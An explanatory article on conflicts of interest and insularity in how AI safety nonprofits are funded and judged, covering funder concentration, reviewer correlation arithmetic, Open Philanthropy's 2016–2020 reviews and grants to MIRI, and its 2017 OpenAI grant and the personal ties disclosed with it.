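# Insularity and conflicts of interest in evaluating AI safety organizations

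## Who funds, runs and judges AI safety organizations

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. A large part of it is alignment research, which tries to build systems that act as people intend. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of this research, and universities do some. Independent alignment nonprofits, which are charities separate from both, also do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, was one of the first. Redwood Research and FAR.AI are newer.

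Researchers have practical reasons to work at nonprofits rather than AI companies or universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes lawyers and communications staff scrutinizing papers before release. FAR.AI's founder, Adam Gleave, says in the same article that university computer science cannot support work at the scale of the largest models. Government agencies fund little alignment research, so the nonprofits rely mostly on donations. Alexander Berger, who runs the field's largest funder, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that infrastructure like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

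Donors' judgement carries a lot of weight. A company with a poor product loses customers, but a nonprofit doing poor research loses its income only if a donor notices, and donors mostly find out by asking other people in the field.

### Where the money comes from

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026.

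Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the funders. (Manifund is itself a small grantmaker, so even the field's accounts come from inside it.) Its largest entries for 2026 are these:

| Funder | Main source of money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
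| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total if all of Manifund's rows are added up, or 69 percent using Coefficient Giving's own lower figure of $351 million. Its share falls to a little over half in the 2026 estimates, partly because they count money by fund rather than by the donor whose fortune it comes from. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he also pledged money to Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in July 2026. The estimates for the OpenAI Foundation are also uncertain, because by November it had not published a list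 of its AI grants.

A funder's share of the total matters less than whether another funder could step in if it left, which is the test of over-concentration that Jack Lewars proposes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). Lewars thinks many of Coefficient's grantees could not find a replacement, and he recalls strategy meetings at which people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He runs an advisory firm for donors and a fund of his own, and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. Some nonprofits spread the risk across several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving and SFF.

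### Four roles and the people who hold them

Judging an organization involves people in four roles. A funder decides whether it gets money. A reviewer assesses its work, usually at a funder's request. A grantee runs the organization and receives the money. A critic publishes unsolicited objections. Scientists in all fields move between these roles, applying for grants one year and sitting on a review panel the next, but AI safety is small enough that people often hold two roles at once.

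FAR.AI takes money from SFF, and in 2026 it also sat on a panel of outside organizations that SFF's administrators consulted about 30 to 35 contested grants to others. Two other research groups, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also sat on the panel. SFF's administrators say its advice was non-binding. The fifteen people who recommend grants at Lightcone Commons include Yudkowsky; Oliver Habryka, who launched the fund; and Lowe Lundin, who heads a different AI safety fund.

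Other people have moved from one role to another. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR, which tests AI companies' models, began as a project there. Transformer reported that Christiano had since become head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

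Critics also have ties to funders. Transformer, which published that account of the field's insularity, disclosed in it that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. When Coefficient staff appealed for job applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one critic asked in reply why good organizations were still short of money if SFF's temporary reviewers could find them in a month or two. The critic disclosed having sometimes been one of those reviewers. Readers need to know about that tie, but it does not invalidate the question, which would be hard to ask without knowing how SFF works.

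### Conflicts of interest and the usual remedies

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider might think could bias it, whether or not it does.

The most familiar conflicts of interest are financial, where the judge or the judge's employer stands to gain or lose money, as Good Ventures does through its stake in Anthropic. Professional conflicts come from current jobs, past jobs and jobs a person hopes to get. Several METR researchers, for instance, came from the companies whose models METR tests. Personal conflicts come from family, romance, friendship and shared housing, which are common in a field concentrated in a few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. An intellectual conflict is a stake in an idea. Someone who has spent ten years on a research program has reasons to want it to look promising, even with no money or friends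 involved. Almost every expert has intellectual conflicts to some degree, and they are not documented.

There are four standard remedies, and each has a cost.

- Disclosure means telling others about the tie. It leaves the tie in place and relies on the audience to discount correctly. It also matters who the audience is. Open Philanthropy had a practice of always disclosing relevant connections to its decision-makers, but from August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organizations.
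- Recusal means withdrawing from the decision. It removes the bias and takes the person's knowledge out along with it.
- Outside reviewers have no tie to lose sleep over. They need time to learn the subject, and a funder has to find them. An organization that takes the funder's money, as FAR.AI does from SFF, is not one in the strict sense.
- Separation of funds cuts the financial tie itself. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

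Separating funds does not remove conflicts that come from friendships or favorite theories, so a funder can be scrupulous about money and still have most of its conflicts of interest.

### Why the work is hard to judge

Even without these ties, assessment would still be difficult because the goal is to prevent a catastrophe. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that extinction is by definition a unique event, so there are few or no past cases to learn from. If no catastrophe happens, it is hard to tell whether any grant prevented it, let alone which one. Environmental groups can count species or measure carbon dioxide, but AI safety funders rely on indirect signs of progress, and which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about how AI will develop.

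People can disagree even about whether safety work helps or harms. A paper that makes models easier to control may also make them more useful, and so speed up the development that its authors worry about. Campos and Schiff cite the example of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post their work. Lightcone's staff shut down one of their core programs because they were seriously unsure whether it had done good or harm.

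The value of funding a team also depends on what would have happened without it. If ten teams are already pursuing the same result, funding an eleventh adds little, however good its paper is. Counts of papers and citations don't measure this. They also leave out work that researchers post on forums instead of in journals, and in a small field they partly measure how often friends cite friends. But a reviewer who ignores these counts has to rely on personal judgement, which is where conflicts of interest do the most damage.

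### Knowing the work and being close to it

The people closest to a piece of alignment research are often the best able to judge it, because they can tell a real advance from a restatement of earlier work and they hear things that outsiders do not. Coefficient's staff consider private information about grantees one of their advantages as funders. In the exchange over hiring, one of them wrote that they knew specific facts that counted against some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether reviewers with more time and context would have made the same choices.

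The best evidence on the trade-off between expertise and bias comes from medicine. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) studied reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health and found that they were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so using only impartial reviewers could make decisions worse. The bias can also be negative. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a study in which the reviewers who knew a topic best gave the harshest critiques. I'd guess the balance is less favorable in AI safety, where ties are closer and reviewers get less feedback on whether they were right, but nobody has run Li's test there.

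In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then the leader of Open Philanthropy, argued that a few enormous successes account for most of the good a philanthropist does, and that a funder should therefore make grants that are more than 90 percent likely to fail if the payoff is large enough. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and he valued their advice more than almost anyone's. He reasoned that if he asked friends to recuse themselves from advising him or seeking grants, he might miss one of the few ideas that mattered. He acknowledged that relying on friends in this way greatly raised the risk of losing objectivity. His safeguards included seeking out the best counterarguments and getting input from staff without the same ties.

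The argument gives a funder a good reason to listen to friends' ideas, but much less reason to let friends assess them, since the funder can send a housemate's idea to a stranger for review. Accepting the argument also makes mistakes harder to catch. If nine grants in ten are expected to fail, a run of failures looks the same whether the grantmaker is bold or just funding friends, and in AI safety it may be unclear for years which grants failed.

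### How much agreement is worth

Asking several insiders may not get around these conflicts of interest. Even if eight of them independently think well of an organization, their individual biases may not cancel out.

Averaging reviewers' judgments reduces errors particular to each reviewer, such as those caused by a hasty reading or a bad mood. It does not reduce a bias that the whole group shares because its members read the same forums, trained under the same mentors or depend on the same funder.

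The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let *n* reviewers have errors of equal variance *v*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* fully independent reviewers it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reviewers the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With eight reviewers and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Adding more such reviewers barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. The 0.5 is an assumption for illustration, and at *r* = 0.2 the result for the same eight reviewers would be 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for dependent sources in general and called them remarkably low.

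Researchers have measured such correlations in panels of AI models that grade other models' answers, and the same arithmetic applies to them as to people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, which made nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges was worth about 2.6 independent ones, though it still outperformed each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one from a family already on the panel.

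The same goes for funders. Lewars concedes that new foundations would add little diversity of views if they hired from the same pool of people. But insiders do disagree about particular grantees and about whether companies like Anthropic do more good than harm, so *r* is well below 1.

Outsiders are also not always better under this formula. If they know less, their errors might have twice the variance of the insiders' errors while still being independent of one another. With *r* = 0.5 among the insiders, about four outsiders would then match the eight insiders.

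## Open Philanthropy's review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2019

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four of its own technical advisors and eight outside academics to read a selection of MIRI's research. It was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found the research especially hard to evaluate. Open Philanthropy explained the resulting grant at length and released nine of the reviews, and MIRI published a reply. The public rarely gets to see this much of how a funder judged an AI safety organization.

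The funder and the grantee already knew each other well. Karnofsky had published a critique of MIRI in 2012, and MIRI's announcement of the grant lists three later rounds of published discussion (MIRI, 2016). Two of the four advisors, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, had taken part in one of them, a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky's views had changed since the critique. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he describes changing his mind fairly dramatically about the importance of AI risk and about the people and ideas associated with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of that movement.

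### The research under review

MIRI's main program at the time, Agent Foundations, was theoretical. All the work under review belonged to a branch of it, highly reliable agent design. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as learning to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned.

Four of the five pieces dealt with logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory accounts for missing information but not for limited computing time. The digit of π at position 10^100 is fixed, so an ideal reasoner must assign the claim "it is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who cannot do the calculation would sensibly assign it 1/10. MIRI wanted a theory of how to assign such probabilities well.

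The remaining piece dealt with reflective reasoning. Suppose a program is designed to replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. If the new version also acts on proofs, the old one needs some basis for relying on those proofs. Gödel's theorems make this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful and consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency.

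Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, argued in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that people are unlikely to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He considered logic the best available tool for studying reasoning under tight limits on computation, though MIRI did not expect real AI systems to be theorem provers.

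### Who reviewed what

MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy divided them up as follows:

| Work | Advisors who reviewed it | Outside reviewers | Reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unpublished draft) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
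| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Christiano, with Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy's staff | 0 | 0 |

The advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Open Philanthropy says it commissioned eight reviewers, but the outside column adds up to seven reviews. Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference.

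Open Philanthropy published all five outside reviews of the three completed papers. Three of the four advisors also let it publish their reviews, four in total, while two other advisor reviews remained unpublished. It withheld the reviewers' names from every review it published. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained how the reviewers' work was divided in an email that Soares later published. The outsiders would judge whether the arguments were sound, how novel and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the theory of reasoning. The advisors would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much it would help with AI risk to do more work of this kind. This division was sensible, since a professor can find a flaw in a proof without having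 any view about AI catastrophe. But it left only insiders to judge whether the work would make AI safer, which was the most important question for the grant.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked with MIRI's staff many times. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

### The advisors' conflicts of interest

Open Philanthropy was particularly worried about a conflict of interest involving Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, so it asked for a selection that favored newer staff, whose work was less likely to include him. It also asked for this because it wanted to see what an additional new hire might contribute.

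The request may have kept one of MIRI's better papers out of the review. Soares's list of the top five results counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single item and included a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. He gave that paper at least a 40 percent chance of impressing outsiders, well above any of the others, but it was not among the five under review. It may have been left out because it built on a framework that Christiano had helped develop. Christiano stayed on the panel and was one of only two people to assess logical induction.

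Open Philanthropy did not mention a broader conflict in its account. According to MIRI, all four advisors had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a rival agenda based on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding such work. Amodei was also working at OpenAI. This doesn't make the advisors' criticism wrong, and people who had thought hard about AI safety in 2016 were bound to have favorite approaches. Still, all four were judging whether MIRI's direction was worth funding after publicly committing to a different one.

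Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows some of this insularity. Asked on the review form for better approaches than MIRI's, one advisor listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, while admitting that the sample was very biased. Another endorsed Christiano's published view that the problem of self-trust was probably not a serious obstacle. The reviews are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether these advisors were recommending their colleagues or themselves. One advisor also revised a review after talking to the others, so the four advisors' opinions were not independent. The outside reviewers had less opportunity to influence one another, so their agreement that most of the work was unimpressive is better evidence.

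### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy summed up the papers as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It also asked the advisors how much work the papers represented overall. In the review's best-known line, it paraphrased them as saying that the output was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have got much more done.

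"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" was the exception. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool in a standard theorem-proving system that lets the system reason about a copy of itself, which can reason about another copy, and so on. Each further level requires assuming that one more very large infinite set exists. The outside reviewer believed this was the first working demonstration of its kind and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had yet applied the tool to the motivating example, a program that updates itself.

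The advisors' reviews of the same paper show that technical quality did little to determine how they judged its value for AI safety. One advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because they expected advanced AI to reason by rules of thumb and use proof only occasionally. The second advisor thought it was about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

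"Inductive Coherence" presents an algorithm that takes a mathematical statement and a number *n* and returns a probability. As *n* grows, the probabilities converge to values consistent with the logical relations between statements. One outside reviewer objected that the running time is doubly exponential in *n*, that a user who stops early probably has no way of knowing how close the answer is to its final value, and that the paper gives no reason to care about the properties it guarantees. The other reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought that opinions could reasonably differ. Soares replied that practical algorithms were never the goal. He wrote that earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so a doubly exponential algorithm was progress.

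"Asymptotic Convergence" did worst in the review. It studies a forecaster who chooses among several prediction methods and learns only later, sometimes much later, how well each one did. In the hardest cases, no strategy can keep up with the best method. For example, if the result of prediction *n* arrives after about exp(*n*) steps, only about log *T* results have arrived by time *T*, too few to learn from. The paper offers a proof that a forecaster can still converge on the right predictions if one of the available methods is already the best possible in a strong sense. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of a central lemma and concluded that the result was not established, though probably repairable. The other wrote that the paper added very little to existing knowledge.

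Those two reviewers disagreed about facts as well. The first thought a postdoc or junior professor would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results and a month or two to write them up correctly, while the second thought any competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. The second knew of no earlier work on unbounded delays, but the first listed earlier papers on delayed feedback, including a 2013 theorem that covers unbounded delays. Both were presumably qualified, but the first seems to have known this area much better. With only two outside reviews per paper, and one for the reflection paper, a verdict could depend a good deal on who agreed to review.

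Most of the advisors did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", partly because Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work and had thought about these topics longer than the other advisors. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. But he was also the advisor who had worked with MIRI, so either his expertise or that connection could explain his optimism, and Open Philanthropy had no way to tell which.

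### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. The review ruled that out. It did not lead to a rejection either, and Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for paying $500,000 for one year:

- Its assessment might be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and conventional funders were unlikely to support it if it turned out to be valuable.
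- MIRI brought people into the field and held unusual views, including a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which made the field's thinking more diverse.
- MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that.
- Its newer research program, based on machine learning, might turn out better.
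- Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy expected to ask for more.

Open Philanthropy also counted in MIRI's favor that it was "particularly well-aligned with our values, particularly with respect to effective altruism". A funder has some reason to care about this, since a grantee who shares its goals needs less supervision. But the criterion favors members of the funder's own movement, so an equally good group of academics outside it would have scored lower.

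Open Philanthropy criticized the institute for undiplomatic communication that had put mainstream AI researchers off AI safety, some unprofessional behavior, and limited contact with academia. It admitted that it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and said it chose the one that best signaled its attitude. Despite their length, the reviews only made it hard to justify the full amount. Open Philanthropy based the rest of its decision on considerations that no outside academic had assessed.

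### A verdict that MIRI predicted

Before the outside reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to forecast the results and say which ones would be informative. He also invited Soares to tell him if the reviews seemed like a waste of time and to suggest something better. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI answered that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

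If that was right, the unfavorable verdict was weak evidence against MIRI. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80 percent of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95 percent of the time if it had not. (Soares's forecast gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20 percent chance of a "good" from outsiders, which fits the first figure. The second is invented.) Someone who started at even odds that MIRI had made real progress should lower that estimate to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 percent, after an unfavorable review. A favorable review would have been much stronger evidence, raising the estimate to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent.

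Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, went further in an email that Open Philanthropy saw in advance. He argued that the ideas that eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who has not spent years on the problem will think they could have come up with them. He took a difficult-looking proof as a sign that MIRI is still confused. He may be partly right, because a good definition often looks obvious afterwards. But if a funder accepted this argument, neither an easy result nor a hard one would count against MIRI, and the funder could not learn much from any panel.

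Soares did make some testable predictions, and his record was mixed. He predicted that reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" would complain that it ignored standard simplifications, and they did. He gave the reflection paper only a 10 percent chance of getting a "good" from outsiders, but it got the best reception of all. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. After one of them found gaps in the proof, he conceded that it was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. If Soares misjudged which paper would impress people, his prediction that real progress would go unrecognized deserves only modest weight.

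Soares's replies contain some evidence that more discussion would have helped. The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why the paper had not used the simplest standard algorithm. Soares answered that the paper contains an example designed to make that algorithm fail, and explained how it fails. He agreed with most of the other outside reviewer's criticisms of the same paper.

MIRI's more substantial reply was that the reviewers had seen two halves of an idea separately. "Inductive Coherence" describes a method that respects logical relations, so two claims that exclude each other get probabilities adding up to no more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" describes a method that respects patterns, so someone who has seen many digits of π comes to treat a distant digit as equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. The obvious methods for achieving the two goals conflicted, and Soares wrote that this conflict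 was what had interested MIRI. Working on it led to logical induction, a single method that achieves both goals. The outside reviewers apparently read one paper each, which made it hard for them to see the connection.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged the difficulty and wrote that it saw no compelling alternative to what it was already doing. Soares hoped that judging MIRI's work would get easier as MIRI built up a record of solving, or failing to solve, its problems. The advisors' view of the work's relevance was easier to test because it depended on what kind of AI people would build. As of 2026, the most capable systems all come from deep learning, the case in which the advisors expected MIRI's work to help least.

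### One favorable review and $3.75 million

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. The new rate of $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the earlier one, and close to the $1.5 million a year it had decided against in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. It had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. It had also received a "very positive review" of logical induction from a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. It described the researcher as interested in AI safety and as outstanding, both in the opinion of at least one of its close advisors and by general reputation in machine learning. It had not previously found anyone who fitted that description so well and was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical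 work.

The case that Open Philanthropy was willing to change its view is fairly strong. In 2016 it singled out logical induction, writing that it would remain substantially uncertain about MIRI's result until MIRI had written it up and Open Philanthropy could review it more thoroughly. MIRI then wrote it up, and a review followed. Open Philanthropy also reported contrary evidence, saying that on balance its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical of MIRI's research, and it claimed only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. If reviewers tend to miss MIRI's successes, as MIRI had said, an enthusiastic review gives a funder much more information than a lukewarm one.

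That last argument works only if the funder did not go looking for enthusiasm. With the illustrative figures above, a favorable review from a single reviewer is four times as likely if the progress is real. If a funder asks ten independent reviewers and reports only that somebody was impressed, the chance of such a report is 89 percent with real progress and 40 percent without it, a ratio of only 2.2. Open Philanthropy's account does not give the number of people it asked about logical induction, but its remark that it could previously find no one comparably excited suggests that it had been looking.

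The standard of evidence had also changed. In 2016 readers could go through the reviews line by line and MIRI could answer them, but in 2017 readers got only a description of the reviewer and a summary of the conclusion. One of the reviewer's three listed qualifications was that an advisor to Open Philanthropy thought well of them, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether the reviewer had ties to MIRI, to that advisor or to Open Philanthropy itself. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also said that at a fuller reassessment two years later it would probably need to see a stronger and more easily evaluated case for relevance, impressive results from the machine learning program, or some new kind of positive impact. A review praising logical induction is mainly evidence of technical quality, which Open Philanthropy had doubted separately.

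If the review of logical induction had been negative, MIRI would probably still have received another $500,000 or so, because Open Philanthropy had already announced a strong chance of renewal. MIRI would have lost only the increase. If so, the new review did affect the decision, and "update" is the better description of what happened. But one opinion seems a weak basis for most of an extra $750,000 a year, and without the review itself, outsiders cannot tell whether it deserved that much weight. Open Philanthropy conceded that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab on this consideration alone. Its other reasons were MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective, history and shared values, all of which it had already liked in 2016.

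According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget from other supporters. This condition was the one outside check. It gave other donors a partial veto, but any who followed Open Philanthropy's judgment were not adding an independent opinion.

### The committee grants

Open Philanthropy changed its procedure for its next general support grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations concerned. Members read material the grantees submitted, met to discuss it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

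Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records that this process led to a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019. The total includes a later top-up. The grant is explained in two short paragraphs. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it set the amount by aggregating the committee's judgments. The explanation includes no new technical assessment, although Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would probably do a more in-depth one after two years.

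| General support grant | Amount | Period | Published basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Long account, with nine reviews |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Summary of one anonymous review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee average |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee average |

Averaging limits the influence of any one program officer, and voting on a fixed budget makes members compare MIRI with other grantees, which the 2016 reviewers mostly did not have to do. But people who already know and trust the same organizations probably share some biases, and discussing a case before voting tends to bring opinions closer together. An average also hides disagreement. If four members would give a grantee nothing and a fifth would give it $5 million, the result is $1 million, the same as if all five had wanted $1 million. Readers of the 2019 explanation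 cannot tell whether all five members mildly supported MIRI or one member strongly did.

The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received up to then. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the money still to come from 2019 would cover roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had aimed for about half, and it generally avoided going higher so that grantees would not depend on it too heavily. The excess came from a new partner, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, who contributed $1.46 million of the grant. Without his share, the grants would have covered about 50 percent. Open Philanthropy's main funders therefore stayed at their usual limit, but MIRI depended on Open Philanthropy's judgement for the whole 60 percent. The committee lasted until February 2022, when two grantmaking teams replaced it.

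### What became of the research

By the time of the 2019 grant, a review like the one in 2016 would have been much harder, because MIRI had announced in late 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it shifted its focus to policy and public communication.

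That effort was separate from Agent Foundations, so its failure does not show that the 2016 reviewers were right about the papers they read. People in the field continued to disagree about those papers. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still described the Agent Foundations approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

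## A funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. That was sixty times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the year before. The grant gave Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them. That researcher and his sister later helped found Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's main donors invested in it. By late 2026 people expected Anthropic's founders and staff to become some of the largest donors to AI safety.

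### The case for the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the benefit to come mainly from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the money itself. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy justified paying so much by arguing that if someone developed transformative AI within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It wanted to be close to an organization that was explicitly trying to build such AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. A funder with close ties could encourage safety work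 there, make the subject more respectable elsewhere and learn how the field was developing. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, so it valued being well placed to respond to events more than any particular line of research.

The forecast about OpenAI's importance has held up well. It is much harder to know whether Karnofsky's board seat, which he held until 2021 according to Fortune (2025), made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities in concrete ways, but when a board member persuades colleagues to spend more time on safety, there is little evidence of it.

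Later reports suggest that the grant's results were disappointing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said that the seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 did so mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article reporting that Dustin Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. OpenAI might still have been less careful without Karnofsky on its board.

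### What the disclosure achieved

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties in two sentences at the end of its account. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (Both men had been among the advisors who reviewed MIRI's work.)

This was frank, but it didn't tell readers how the ties had affected the decision. Open Philanthropy did not mention any recusal or name the grant investigator, so readers could not tell whether Karnofsky had led the investigation or approved a grant that would put him on a board.

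Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates rested "in large part" on the views of its technical advisors, and it also discussed the grant with them. Two of those advisors worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say that it left the two out of these conversations, so OpenAI's own employees may have helped it conclude that OpenAI was one of the two most important organizations to be close to.

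Open Philanthropy also talked to several other organizations, including safety groups and AI labs, but published none of their opinions. It had released nine reviews of MIRI's research for a $500,000 grant, but wrote that communicating its full thinking on the $30 million grant would be "prohibitively difficult". Similar technical reviews would not have helped much here, since the case for the grant did not depend on the quality of particular papers. But Open Philanthropy could have asked someone without friends at OpenAI to assess whether a board seat was worth the price, and published the assessment.

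OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the partnership was a favor to friends.

The disclosure made it possible for outsiders to raise the conflict of interest, and critics did so almost immediately. But the disclosure was written for a single grant in 2017, and it went out of date. Karnofsky later wrote that his wife had worked at OpenAI and held equity in it. A nonprofit has no shares to give its staff, so she must have received the equity after the disclosure, once OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm.

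### Buying influence and needing to be close

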